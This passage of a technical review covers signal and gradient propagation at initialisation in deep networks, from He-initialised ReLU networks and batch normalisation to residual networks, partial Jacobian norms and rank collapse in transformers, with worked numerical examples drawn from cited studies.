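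The number of weights does not explain this result. A network with half its hidden layers 30 units wide and half 10 units wide has about 500 weights per hidden layer on average, compared with 400 at a constant width of 20, yet it started training later. But every network used the same learning rate of 0.01, and 20% accuracy is only twice what guessing gives. The experiment shows that β predicts the start of training at a shared learning rate, but it did not test how much of the delay would remain if each network had its own rate.

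Getting the weight variance wrong can do far more damage than narrow layers. Hanin and Rolnick found that the Keras and PyTorch libraries at the time truncated He's normal distribution at two standard deviations, which lowers its variance to about 77% of the intended value. The average squared gradient then shrinks by 23% per layer, whereas fluctuations at width 100 lower the typical squared gradient by only about 2.5% per layer.

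Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, Tax and Loog (2026) studied the forward signal in *The Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Deep ReLU Networks*. They compared the variance of an output over random weights and inputs, which He's rule keeps constant, with its variance over a dataset in one network. They proved that the output's kurtosis, a measure of how much rare extreme values dominate, grows without limit as layers of bounded width are added. For Gaussian weights, their recursion makes the kurtosis grow by a factor of about 1 + 5/n per layer, the same rate as the mean square of the gradient factor. They conclude that the variance over any finite dataset tends to zero in nearly every network.

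They then drew 10,000 networks of width 10 for each of several initialisations and passed the whole CIFAR-10 training set through them. Under He's rule, the variance after 80 layers was below 0.001 in 90% of the networks. Narrow layers are only part of the reason, because deep ReLU networks make inputs more alike at any width. Even in an infinitely wide network, the variance across unrelated inputs would fall to less than 1% of the total by that depth.

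In their training runs on CIFAR-10, every random initialisation they tried, including orthogonal weights, failed in the deepest networks, which had up to 100 layers of 10 units or 500 layers of 200 units. A deterministic method called ZerO, which sets most layers to the identity, still worked. Each run lasted only 500 steps, at a learning rate fixed for each width, so the failures are better evidence of a slow start than of an inability to train.

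In *Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis of Deep Narrow Neural Networks*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2022) tried to train a 1,000-layer ReLU network on MNIST under He's rule with six learning rates from 0.00001 to 1, and training failed at all of them. A network of the same depth and width did train with a different initialisation. A 4,000-layer version of that network reached a training loss of 0.0055 and a test accuracy of 97.48%.

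Fluctuations alone probably do not explain the failure under He's rule. The hidden layers had 795 units, so β was about 6.3 and the typical squared factor about 0.04. A gradient a fifth of its average length should not make training fail at every learning rate across five orders of magnitude. The unevenness between layers and the growing similarity of inputs may both have contributed, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

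For the initialisation that worked, the gradients of the individual layers predict trainability correctly, but the input-output Jacobian does not. In each hidden layer, 784 units copy the pixels, ten carry the outputs forward and one computes a random combination of the pixels. Large biases keep the ten output units positive, so that ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the last layer subtracts these biases. At the start, no weights connect the pixels to the output units, so the network gives zero for every image and all the singular values of its input-output Jacobian are zero. But the partial Jacobian from each hidden layer to the output has ten singular values equal to 1. The output error therefore reaches every hidden layer with its norm unchanged, and each of these layers has a copy of the pixels, so every hidden layer can start to learn.

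### Reducing the fluctuations

Making the width proportional to the depth keeps β constant. Hanin notes that, for a given total number of hidden units, β is smallest when all hidden layers have the same width. Arpit and Bengio found that in 10-layer ReLU networks under He's rule, as the width rose from 100 to 4,060, each layer's gradient norm came closer to the product of the input length and the output error, and varied less between examples. They also proved that the gradient norms are close to this product for all training examples at once with high probability, but their bound requires the width to grow roughly with the square of the depth. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the deviations of all layers are in the same direction, whereas independent deviations partly cancel.

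Orthogonal weights remove the fluctuations that come from the weight matrix, but the pattern of active units in a ReLU layer is still random, so the variance only falls from 5/n to about 3/n. For 200 layers of 100 units, this lowers β from 10 to about 6 and raises the typical squared factor from 0.007 to 0.05, which is still far from 1.

Orthogonal weights help tanh networks more than ReLU networks. *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights* (Day, Kahn and Roberts, 2023) showed that the fluctuations of the pre-activations grow linearly with depth for Gaussian weights but, to leading order in 1/width, do not grow for orthogonal ones. *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (Guillen, 2026) derived layer-by-layer equations that explain this stability for activation functions whose signal variance tends to zero with depth. As the variance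 shrinks, tanh becomes increasingly linear, so later layers add almost no fluctuation. Elsewhere on the critical curve, the slopes keep fluctuating. With a bias variance of 0.05, Caesar predicts that the log of the typical squared gradient still falls by 0.51/n per layer with orthogonal weights, compared with 1.68/n for Gaussian ones.

A slightly larger weight variance can also bring the typical gradient back to 1. For tanh networks 64 units wide with the same bias variance, Caesar found that the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 of its output value at the infinite-width critical point and 0.83 with the larger weight variance. In the 200-layer ReLU example, the weight variance would have to rise by about 2.5%. The gradient would still vary between draws, and the average squared factor would grow to about 150, since no weight variance keeps both the average and the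 typical value at 1.

Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, derived the exact correction for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. At width 2 with a slope of 0.1, the typical activation length under He's rule falls by more than half at every layer. Lengths still vary between draws after the correction, so they propose drawing several sets of weights and keeping one whose output has about the right length. The standard deviation of the log length grows like the square root of depth, so the number of candidates needs to grow only at that rate. In the 200-layer ReLU example, about one corrected draw in six would have a squared factor between 0.5 and 2. But this method selects for a good forward signal, which is only weakly correlated with the backward one, so the gradients of the chosen network still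 need checking.

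## Batch-normalised networks: large initial gradients that do not always prevent training

The remedies described so far set the initial weights so that signals keep their size. Batch normalisation instead rescales the signals at every layer, whatever the weights. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced the method and added it to Inception, an image network. This cut the number of steps needed to reach 72.2% validation accuracy on ImageNet from 31.0 million to 13.3 million. With a learning rate five times higher and several other changes, the normalised network needed only 2.1 million steps. The original network's parameters overflowed at that learning rate.

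Batch normalisation makes gradients unstable at initialisation in deep networks without skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged), although Ioffe and Szegedy also expected it to keep gradients stable. Many of these networks still train.

### One normalisation step

Suppose a unit has pre-activations of 9, 3, 3 and 1 on a batch of four examples. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 3. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. It then multiplies these values by γ, adds β, and passes the result to the activation function. Both γ and β are trained parameters, and they usually start at 1 and 0 respectively. A small constant ε, added to the variance, prevents division by zero.

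Each normalised value depends on the whole batch, so the Jacobian of the normalisation step has to cover all the examples together. Adding a constant to all the pre-activations in the batch, or stretching them away from their mean, leaves the normalised values unchanged. For a batch of B examples with standard deviation s, the Jacobian therefore has two singular values equal to zero and B − 2 equal to 1/s. Backpropagation divides the error by s, so a small spread within the batch means a large gradient.

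### Why the gradients explode

Ioffe and Szegedy conjectured that batch normalisation brings the singular values of each layer's Jacobian close to 1. They treated the map from one layer's normalised values to the next as linear, and assumed that different units are uncorrelated. A linear map J whose inputs and outputs are both uncorrelated with variance 1 must satisfy J J^T = I, so all its singular values are 1. They acknowledged that real layers are not linear.

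With ReLU the argument fails, as a short calculation for wide layers and large batches shows. A normalised pre-activation is roughly a standard normal variable. After ReLU, its mean square is ½, but its mean is no longer zero, and its variance is only

½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341

The next layer's weights, with variance σ_w² divided by the width, turn this into pre-activations with a variance of 0.341σ_w² across the batch. On the way back, normalisation divides the squared error by 0.341σ_w², the weights multiply it by σ_w², and the slopes of ReLU halve it. The squared error therefore grows at each layer by a factor of

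½ / 0.341 = π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467

The weight variance cancels, so changing it cannot prevent the large gradients. Without normalisation, the forward pass would keep the constant part of the signal, and the forward and backward passes would have the same factor of ½, as in He's rule. Batch normalisation removes the constant part and scales up the rest, which also enlarges the gradient.

Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, derived the exact factor for infinitely wide Gaussian networks and batches of at least four examples. For a linear network it is (B − 2)/(B − 3). The table gives values from their formulas and the resulting growth in the error's length over 50 ReLU layers.

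| Batch size | Factor per layer, linear | Factor per layer, ReLU | Growth in length, 50 ReLU layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.08 | 2 trillion |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.79 | 2 million |
| 32 | 1.03 | 1.52 | 36,000 |
| 128 | 1.01 | 1.48 | 18,000 |
| Very large | 1 | 1.467 | 14,000 |

Small batches make the gradient explosion worse because their standard deviation varies a lot between units, and dividing by an unusually small standard deviation greatly amplifies the error.

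Yang and colleagues proved that the factor exceeds 1 for every activation function, provided that all pairs of examples in a batch become equally correlated with depth. In their simulations, this happened with ReLU, tanh and most other common functions. The factor is smallest for linear networks. Philipp and colleagues had already found exploding gradients in batch-normalised networks by experiment. *The Disharmony between BN and ReLU Causes Gradient Explosion* (Paik and Choi, 2023) found that gradients exploded at roughly the predicted rate in standard image networks without skip connections, more slowly in residual networks, and not at all in networks without batch normalisation.

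### Which depths train

Yang and colleagues trained ReLU networks 384 units wide on MNIST, varying the depth and the batch size. Networks with more than about 50 layers did not train at any batch size tested. The boundary between trainable and untrainable networks was much the same when they used RMSProp, switched to CIFAR-10, or kept the training batch at 1,000 examples and computed the normalisation statistics over smaller groups.

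They compared the boundary with 16 times the gradient's depth scale, or 16/ln λ, where λ is the factor by which the gradient's squared length grows per layer. This is about 42 layers for very large batches and 28 for batches of eight. Over that depth, the squared length grows by a factor of e^16, or about nine million, and the length by a factor of about 3,000. The multiple of 16, like the 6 in the limit of 6ξ_c for networks without normalisation, comes from a fit rather than from theory.

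Gradients also explode in the networks that trained. In a 20-layer network with large batches, the error grows about 46-fold during backpropagation, which would fail a simple test for exploding gradients.

The experiment is an imperfect test of trainability, because it reports test accuracy and sets the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, without tuning it for each depth. Some of the deeper networks might have trained at a smaller rate, although no single rate suits layers whose gradients differ by a factor of thousands.

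Further experiments support a link between the growth factor and the trainable depth. Yang and colleagues made the networks closer to linear at initialisation by lowering γ for tanh or raising β for ReLU. This made deeper networks trainable, in close agreement with the theory. Raising ε to around 1, far above its usual value, removed the gradient explosion and made very deep networks trainable.

But making the networks more linear also slows the loss of information about which examples are similar, so these experiments don't establish that gradient size alone causes the depth limit. In deep batch-normalised networks, all pairs of examples become equally dissimilar, much as in the chaotic phase. With ReLU and large batches, each layer shrinks the differences between the correlations of different pairs to about 73% of their previous size.

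### Scale-invariant weights

To find out why networks with exploding gradients can train, Yang and colleagues recorded the weights and gradients during the first ten steps. Before training, the weights had the same size in every layer, and the gradients grew exponentially towards the input. After a single step, the weights grew exponentially towards the input, while the gradients were about equally large over many layers and became tiny only far from the output.

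The explanation lies in a symmetry. If a weight matrix W feeds into a normalisation step, multiplying W by 10 multiplies the pre-activations, their mean and their standard deviation by 10, and the normalised values stay the same. In the example above, 90, 30, 30 and 10 also become 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. Such weights are called scale-invariant. In ReLU networks without normalisation, a change in one layer's scale needs a compensating change in the next, but here no other layer has to change. For any c > 0, the loss C satisfies

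C(cW) = C(W)

Differentiating both sides with respect to W gives

∇C(cW) = ∇C(W)/c

so weights ten times larger have a gradient ten times smaller. Differentiating again shows that the curvature is a hundred times smaller. By the one-step formula, the best learning rate for W is then a hundred times larger, and the best decrease in the loss, |g|²/(2κ), stays exactly the same. The raw gradient norm has changed tenfold without any change in what a well-chosen step can achieve.

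*Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the course of learning depends only on the relative step, η|g|/|W|, which is the length of the update divided by the length of the weights. Multiplying W by c divides this ratio by c², which is why *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) treats a c-fold increase in the initial weights as equivalent to dividing their learning rate by c².

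Scale invariance also makes gradient descent correct steps that are too large. Changing only the length of W leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along W, a point that *AdamP* (2020) proves in one line. Each step is therefore perpendicular to the weights and lengthens them:

|W_new|² = |W|² + η²|g|²

Longer weights have smaller gradients, so the next step is smaller relative to the weights' length. The table shows three layers whose weights start with length 1, trained at a learning rate of 0.1, under the simplifying assumption that each layer's gradient changes only because its weights get longer.

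| | Layer near the output | Middle layer | Layer near the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial gradient | 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| First relative step | 10% | 10,000% | 1,000,000% |
| Weight length after one step | 1.005 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Gradient after one step | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second relative step | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Relative step after 5,000 steps | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

After one step, the two layers with exploding gradients have gradients of the same size, because the larger gradient has produced the larger weight norm. The middle layer then learns more slowly than the layer near the output, but has almost caught up after 5,000 steps. The layer near the input barely changes in that time and would need about 50 million steps to catch up.

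This matches the account Yang and colleagues give. In shallower networks, the balance after the first step is good enough for training. In deeper ones, the exploding gradient at initialisation makes the first step enlarge the early layers' weights so much that these layers hardly learn afterwards. They consider this the main reason, apart from numerical problems, why networks with more than 50 layers fail to train.

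Paik and Choi also found that the explosion fades early in training, but they attribute this mainly to the activations of different units becoming more correlated. In their theory, perfectly correlated activations would lower the factor per layer from 1.47 to 0.76, so gradients would vanish slightly. Both mechanisms can operate together, but the evidence that correlations are the main cause is weaker, because it comes largely from tracking several quantities through a sample training run.

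Dividing each layer's initial gradient by the norm of its weights does not correct the prediction, because all layers start with the same weight norm and so the ratio explodes too. The ratio becomes informative only once training has begun. In a 19-layer batch-normalised image network trained on CIFAR-100, Yang and colleagues found that the ratio was about equal across layers after ten passes through the data.

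Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, speeds up this levelling. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, works out the balance for a decay strength λ. Each step lengthens the squared weights by η²|g|² and shrinks them by about 2ηλ|W|², and the two cancel when

|g|/|W| = √(2λ/η)

The right-hand side is the same for every normalised layer. For a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, it is about 0.045. The layers began with different ratios but all quickly converged to this value, so their initial gradients had little effect on their relative steps for most of training.

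The invariance is only approximate in practice. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) lists biases, residual connections and the unnormalised last layer among the things that break it. The constant ε also breaks it when the weights are very small.

### Orthogonal weights and bounded gradients

Yang and colleagues called the explosion unavoidable, but their proof is for Gaussian weights. Meterez, Joudaki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, proved that one kind of batch-normalised network avoids it at any depth. The result requires that:

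- the weight matrices are square, random and orthogonal;
- the network has no activation function apart from the normalisation;
- the batch has as many examples as each layer has units;
- no example in the batch is a linear combination of the others;
- the normalisation rescales each unit but does not subtract its mean;
- the loss has a bounded slope with respect to the network's output.

The proof follows the matrix X that holds the activations of the whole batch at one layer. Its isometry gap is

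−ln(geometric mean / arithmetic mean)

where both means are over the squared singular values of X. The gap is zero if all the singular values are equal, and infinite if any of them is zero. For the two-by-two matrix A from the start, with squared singular values 1.96 and 0.04, it is −ln(0.28/1), or about 1.27.

Orthogonal weights leave the gap unchanged. Normalisation never widens it and on average narrows it, so the expected gap shrinks exponentially with depth. Once it is close to zero, all units have nearly the same size across the batch, and normalisation has almost nothing left to amplify. The amount that each layer can add to the log of the gradient norm shrinks with the gap, so the total stays finite however many layers there are. For width d, the bound is

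E[ln |∇C|] ≤ K d⁵ (gap³ + 1)

where ∇C is the gradient for any one layer's weights, the gap is that of the input batch, and K is a constant.

The bound does not depend on depth, but it is far too loose to be numerically useful. At a width of 100, d⁵ is ten billion, and the bound is on the logarithm of the gradient norm. It also limits only the average logarithm, so rare draws of the weights could still give enormous gradients, as in narrow ReLU networks. The experiments on CIFAR-10 are more informative. With orthogonal weights, the first layer's gradient stayed roughly constant as depth increased to 1,000 layers, whereas with Gaussian weights it grew exponentially. Standard batch normalisation, which does subtract the mean, gave similar results.

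The condition on the batch is necessary. When Meterez and colleagues put repeated images into a batch, the gradients exploded despite the orthogonal weights. Batches from common image datasets usually met the condition, but a batch can meet it and still be close to violating it. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) proves that, near batches that violate the condition, normalisation can drive two almost identical inputs far apart even with orthogonal weights.

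The absence of activation functions is a bigger restriction. Gradients explode least in linear networks, even with Gaussian weights. For batches of 100, the infinite-width factor of 98/97 makes the error only about 170 times longer over 1,000 layers, while ReLU networks exceed that growth within 30 layers. Meterez and colleagues found that gradients exploded again when they added tanh or sine activations to their orthogonal networks.

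They prevented this by multiplying the normalised values by a gain that shrinks towards zero with depth, which makes the activation functions increasingly linear and keeps the sum of the growth rates finite. With this change, tanh and sine networks of 100, 500 and 1,000 layers reached similar training accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a shared learning rate of 0.001. They also did much better than linear networks, so they had not become linear themselves. The method does not work for ReLU, because the gain only rescales ReLU's output and the next normalisation removes that scaling. A positive shift β, as in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, does make ReLU more linear.

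## Residual networks and transformers: measuring the Jacobian norm directly

Most modern deep networks have skip connections, which carry the input of a group of layers past the group and add it to the output. The group and its skip connection form a residual block, which computes

x^l = x^(l−1) + F_l(x^(l−1))

where F_l, the residual branch, stands for the layers inside the block. If B_l is the Jacobian of the branch, the Jacobian of the block is I + B_l, where I is the identity matrix. The input-output Jacobian of L blocks is then

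J = (I + B_L)(I + B_(L−1)) ⋯ (I + B_1)

Multiplying out the brackets gives I, plus the sum of all the B_l, plus products of two or more of them. The term I carries the output error back to the input unchanged, even if no error passes back through any of the branches.

Skip connections therefore protect against vanishing gradients but make exploding gradients more likely. If the weights are random and independent with mean zero, the cross-terms between I and B_l average to zero, so a block has a mean squared singular value of 1 + χ, where χ is the layer factor of the branch alone. A ReLU layer under He's rule has χ = 1, which keeps the average gradient constant in a network without skip connections. As a residual branch, the same layer doubles the mean squared singular value at every block, which multiplies it by about 10^15 over 50 blocks.

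### Isometry with any activation function

The remedy is to use weaker residual branches in networks with more blocks. Tarnowski and colleagues studied networks with L blocks of width N, one layer per branch and a weight variance of σ_w²/(LN). The mean squared singular value of each block's Jacobian is then about 1 + c/L, and the product over all blocks tends to e^c as L grows. The constant c is σ_w² times the mean squared slope of the activation function, averaged over the layers.

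They derived the spectrum with free probability, as Pennington and colleagues had done for plain networks, and found that in wide and deep networks it depends on c alone. Other properties of the activation function, and the choice between Gaussian and orthogonal weights, affect each block only by an amount of order 1/L², which vanishes even when summed over L blocks. The S-transform of the squared singular values is

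S(z) = e^(−c(1 + 2z))

so their mean is e^c and their relative variance is 2c. The table gives the range of the singular values, from a formula in the same paper.

| c | Mean squared singular value | Smallest singular value | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 0.125 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 4.59 |

The limits do not depend on depth, and simulated networks with only 10 blocks matched the theory. For ReLU, c is σ_w²/2, so σ_w² = 0.25 gives the middle row. A plain ReLU network cannot come close to isometry, but in a residual network the skip connection carries the directions that the ReLU removes. Isometry is perfect at c = 0, where the branches contribute nothing and the network is the identity.

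Tarnowski and colleagues tested whether networks with the same Jacobian spectrum also learn alike by training residual networks with 10 and 20 blocks on CIFAR-10. They used seven activation functions, counting two versions of leaky ReLU, and chose σ_w for each so that c was 0.125. The measured spectra coincided. Most of the training accuracy curves were also similar, more so than when all the networks had the same weight variance. The exception was the logistic sigmoid, which trained much more slowly. They attribute this to pre-activations that grow faster with depth and push units into the flat parts of the sigmoid.

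### Estimating the norm with random vectors

Formulas like these are harder to derive for architectures with convolutions, normalisation or attention, but the mean squared singular value is easy to measure. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, defined the averaged partial Jacobian norm between layer k and a later layer l as

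𝒥^(k,l) = E[|∂h^l/∂h^k|²]/n_l

where |·|² is the squared Frobenius norm, n_l is the width of layer l, and E is the average over random draws of the weights. This is the mean squared singular value of the Jacobian between the two layers, averaged over draws.

Computing the full Jacobian would take one backward pass for each unit in layer l. A cheaper method uses random vectors:

1. Draw a vector v whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.
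2. Treat v as the error at layer l and backpropagate it to layer k.
3. Take the squared length of the result and divide it by n_l.
4. Average over several vectors and several draws of the weights.

This works because backpropagation multiplies the squared length of a random error, on average, by the mean squared singular value. For example, suppose the matrix is A from the start, with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and each entry of the random error v is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The squared length after backpropagation is 3.92 when the two entries agree and 0.08 when they differ. The average is 2, and dividing by the number of entries gives the mean squared singular value of 1. The two results are far apart only because A is a 2 × 2 matrix. For a layer of 500 units whose singular values are close to each other, the estimate from a single normally distributed vector is typically off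 by about 6%.

### A test near the output

If a network repeats the same block many times, one measurement just before the output is enough to test for criticality. The norm across the whole network also depends on the early layers, where the signal variance still depends on the input. The variance has usually settled by the last layers, so Doshi and colleagues measured the norm across a single layer there to estimate the limiting layer factor χ. Measuring one layer also avoids the random fluctuations that build up when many layer Jacobians are multiplied together. In networks with 50 layers of 500 units, averaged over 100 draws, the critical lines they found agreed very well with infinite-width theory.

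However, the test can miss a slow divergence, as in a residual network without normalisation that uses erf, an S-shaped activation function similar to tanh. Its layer factor approaches 1 from above, but the gap shrinks only as 1/√l. With σ_w = 1, no biases and an initial signal variance of 1, the factor at layer 50 is about 1.1. Earlier layers have larger factors, so by the infinite-width recursion the mean squared singular value grows several thousand-fold over 50 layers, compared with about 117-fold if every layer's factor were 1.1. Doshi and colleagues call such networks subcritical, because the norm grows faster than any power of depth but more slowly than an exponential.

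### Layer normalisation with a full-strength skip connection

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's units and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation, it does this separately for each example. Doshi and colleagues analysed blocks of the form

h^(l+1) = W φ(LN(h^l)) + b + a h^l

where LN is layer normalisation and a is the strength of the skip connection. The normalised pre-activations have variance 1 at every depth, so two constants describe the branch. It adds a variance of v = σ_w² E[φ(z)²] + σ_b² to the signal, and its squared slopes contribute g = σ_w² E[φ′(z)²], where z is a standard normal variable. The signal variance q^l and the layer factor are then

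q^(l+1) = v + a² q^l,  χ_l = a² + g/q^l

At full strength, a = 1, the variance grows by v at every block, so q^l is roughly vl and

χ_l ≈ 1 + g/(vl)

Every branch adds an output of the same size to a growing signal, so later blocks change the signal proportionally less. The layer factor therefore tends to 1 for any weight variance, and the mean squared singular value grows only as l^(g/v). Without biases, the weight variance cancels from g/v, and for ReLU g/v equals 1. Over 100 blocks, the mean squared singular value then grows about 100-fold and the length of the error vector about tenfold.

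The network is critical but not isometric. By the addition rule for relative variances, block l of a residual ReLU network with Gaussian weights and no biases adds 2/(l + 1) to the relative variance, for a total of about 8 over 100 blocks. A plain Gaussian ReLU network of the same depth has a relative variance of 200, while Tarnowski and colleagues obtained 0.25 with c = 0.125.

With a weaker skip connection, the layer factor settles at a² + (1 − a²)g/v. For a ReLU network whose bias variance is half its weight variance, g/v is ½. The factor is then 0.5 without a skip connection and 0.905 with a = 0.9, so the depth scale of the gradient lengthens from 1.4 to 10 layers. Only a = 1 makes this depth scale infinite for every initialisation. It remains infinite when full-strength skip connections are combined with batch normalisation, even though batch normalisation makes gradients explode exponentially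 in plain networks.

Doshi and colleagues tested these predictions by recording training accuracy and searching over learning rates, which measures trainability fairly directly. Fully connected networks with 50 layers, layer normalisation and a = 1 trained successfully on Fashion-MNIST across the whole range of weight and bias variances they tried.

They also trained MLP-Mixers on CIFAR-10. These image networks alternate between layers that combine different patches and layers that combine the features within each patch. With 100 blocks and a = 0.5, the networks trained well only near the critical line, but with a = 1, the value in the original architecture, they trained well from a variety of initialisations.

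The third architecture was ResNet110, a convolutional residual network, with layer normalisation in place of its usual batch normalisation. At σ_w² = 2 and without biases, training accuracy rose steadily with a. The theory for fully connected ReLU networks predicts that every value of a is critical here, but the measured layer factor was below 1 for weaker skip connections, probably because convolutions create correlations between neighbouring positions that the theory leaves out. The direct measurement was therefore a better guide to training than the formula.

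None of these experiments isolates the effect of the gradient, because a stronger skip connection also carries more of the input forward unchanged, which helps the network keep different inputs apart.

### How attention makes tokens alike

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and each token has its own vector. Each transformer block has two residual branches. For each token, the attention branch computes a weighted average of the token vectors and multiplies it by a value matrix. It computes the weights by comparing pairs of tokens using a query matrix and a key matrix. The other branch is a small feed-forward network (MLP) that acts on each token separately.

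At initialisation, the attention weights are often close to uniform, so every token receives nearly the same average. Over many blocks, the token vectors come to point in the same direction. Researchers call this rank collapse because the matrix whose rows are the token vectors approaches a matrix of rank 1.

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, calculated how fast this happens with uniform attention, linear MLPs and no layer normalisation. Let m be the squared length of the average token vector and d the mean squared distance of the tokens from that average. With an attention branch of strength r, each attention step multiplies m by 1 + r² on average and leaves d unchanged. The MLP multiplies both by the same factor. For long sequences, the average cosine between two tokens is about m/(m + d).

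Suppose the cosine starts at 0.1, with m = 0.1 and d = 0.9. Ten blocks with r = 1 multiply m by 1,024, which raises the cosine to 0.99. With r = 1/√10, m grows only 2.6-fold and the cosine reaches 0.22. A branch strength proportional to 1/√L keeps the tokens distinct at any depth. The residual networks of Tarnowski and colleagues use the same scaling, with branch weights whose variance is proportional to 1/L.

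Rank collapse makes the gradients of the query and key matrices vanish. These matrices only determine how much weight each token receives, and if all the token vectors are identical, every weighted average of them is the same vector. Noci and colleagues proved that the two gradients are exactly zero in this case. In their measurements on deep transformers without branch scaling, the gradients of the queries and keys shrank with depth while those of the values grew. The total gradient norm can therefore look normal when the network cannot learn where to attend. The input-output Jacobian can also look normal, because errors still pass back through the skip connections and the value matrices.

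Noci and colleagues trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on German–English translation. Without branch scaling, the deeper networks started with more closely aligned tokens and were harder to train. The researchers used Adam, which can partly compensate for uneven gradients.

Attention can also fail in the opposite way. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* describes entropy collapse, in which overly large query and key weights make attention concentrate on very few tokens and training becomes unstable. *Transformers Get Stable* proposes an initialisation that keeps the average size of outputs and gradients constant through the model, and reports using it to train transformers with 1,000 layers.

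### Two exponents that predict the final loss

Since token similarity and gradient size can go wrong separately, Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, measured both at initialisation. They used transformers with one attention head, tanh MLPs and layer normalisation, and defined two exponents:

- The angle exponent λ_a is the logarithm of the factor by which one layer multiplies 1 − cosine for two nearly parallel tokens. Tokens collapse if it is negative and move apart if it is positive.
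- The gradient exponent λ_g is the rate at which the squared Frobenius norm of the input-output Jacobian changes with depth, so that the norm grows like e^(λ_g L). They estimated it by backpropagating random vectors through 16 layers.

In a plain wide tanh network, χ determines both the angle exponent and the gradient exponent, and they change sign together, but in a transformer they change sign at different points. Attention pulls tokens together, and the MLPs push them apart if their weights are large enough. In one example with a branch strength of 1/√8, tokens collapsed when σ_w was below about 2 and settled at a fixed angle when it was larger. The gradient exponent reaches zero at a smaller σ_w than the angle exponent, so between those two values gradients explode while tokens still collapse.

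Cowsik and colleagues found that these two exponents, computed before training, predicted the final test loss well. They also concluded that it is necessary and sufficient for both exponents to be zero to reach the lowest loss. Test loss is only indirect evidence of trainability, but the result suggests that the Jacobian norm alone is not enough to predict trainability in transformers, as expected from the effect of rank collapse on queries and keys.

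Both exponents are close to zero when the branches are weak, which helps to explain why a branch strength of 1/√L works. As the branches get stronger, the settings that make one exponent zero differ more from those that make the other zero, so a deeper model needs weaker branches to keep both exponents close to zero. Cowsik and colleagues also measured the exponents with causal attention, which language models use to generate text and which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Both exponents tended to be higher, but they depended on the weights and branch strength in much the same way.

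The Jacobians change considerably once training begins. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) measured them at the public training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. Training raised the largest singular values of individual layers, but the directions that consecutive layers stretch most became less aligned. The model as a whole therefore stretched small changes only moderately, and the average amount of stretching per layer settled early in training.

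### Transformers without normalisation

In a pre-LN transformer, each residual branch begins with layer normalisation. Some recent designs instead apply tanh(αx) or erf(αx) to every entry, where α is a trainable number. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) calculates the averaged partial Jacobian norm for both designs and measures it in vision transformers, whose tokens are image patches.

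In both designs, the variance q of the token vectors eventually grows in proportion to the number of blocks. The contribution of an MLP branch to the layer factor is proportional to the mean squared slope of the step at its entrance. Layer normalisation divides by √q, so its squared slope is 1/q. The slope of erf is close to zero except for entries near zero, and the share of such entries falls only like 1/√q. The branches therefore weaken more slowly with depth than under layer normalisation. Between block b and the last block B, the norm grows approximately as follows:

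- with layer normalisation, (B/b)^ζ
- with erf or tanh, exp((√B − √b)/√λ)

The constants ζ and λ depend on the initial weights, and ζ is at most 1. With erf or tanh the growth is subcritical, as in the residual erf networks of Doshi and colleagues. For the default weights of the vision transformer in the experiments, ζ is about 0.66, and 1/√λ is about 0.49 for erf with α = 1. From block 128 back to block 32, the norm therefore grows about 2.5-fold with layer normalisation and about 16-fold with erf. Multiplying all the weights except the queries and keys by four leaves ζ unchanged but makes 1/√λ 16 times larger.

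The theory assumes that attention is uniform and that all pairs of tokens are equally similar, which isn't true for real images. Even so, in 128-block networks on CIFAR-100 images, the predicted norms were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured ones in the middle and later blocks.

Rank collapse does not cause the faster growth. According to the theory, the cosine similarity between tokens tends to 1 with layer normalisation but stays below 1 with erf. With layer normalisation, its gap from 1 shrinks like b^−(1−ζ). Larger attention weights lower ζ, so gradients grow more slowly but tokens become similar sooner.

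Alekseev then trained both designs on CIFAR-100, mostly for 10 to 20 passes through the data, with one run per setting. At a shared learning rate, the pre-LN networks learned about equally fast at every depth tested. The erf networks learned more slowly as depth increased and eventually failed, though those with a smaller initial α failed only at greater depths. In 12-block networks, making the initial weights up to four times larger destabilised erf versions with larger α but not the pre-LN version.

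These results agree with the predicted gradient growth. But deeper erf networks could train at a lower learning rate, so the failures were partly due to a learning rate that was too high. Starting at α = 0.1 slowed training substantially, so smaller gradients were not always better.

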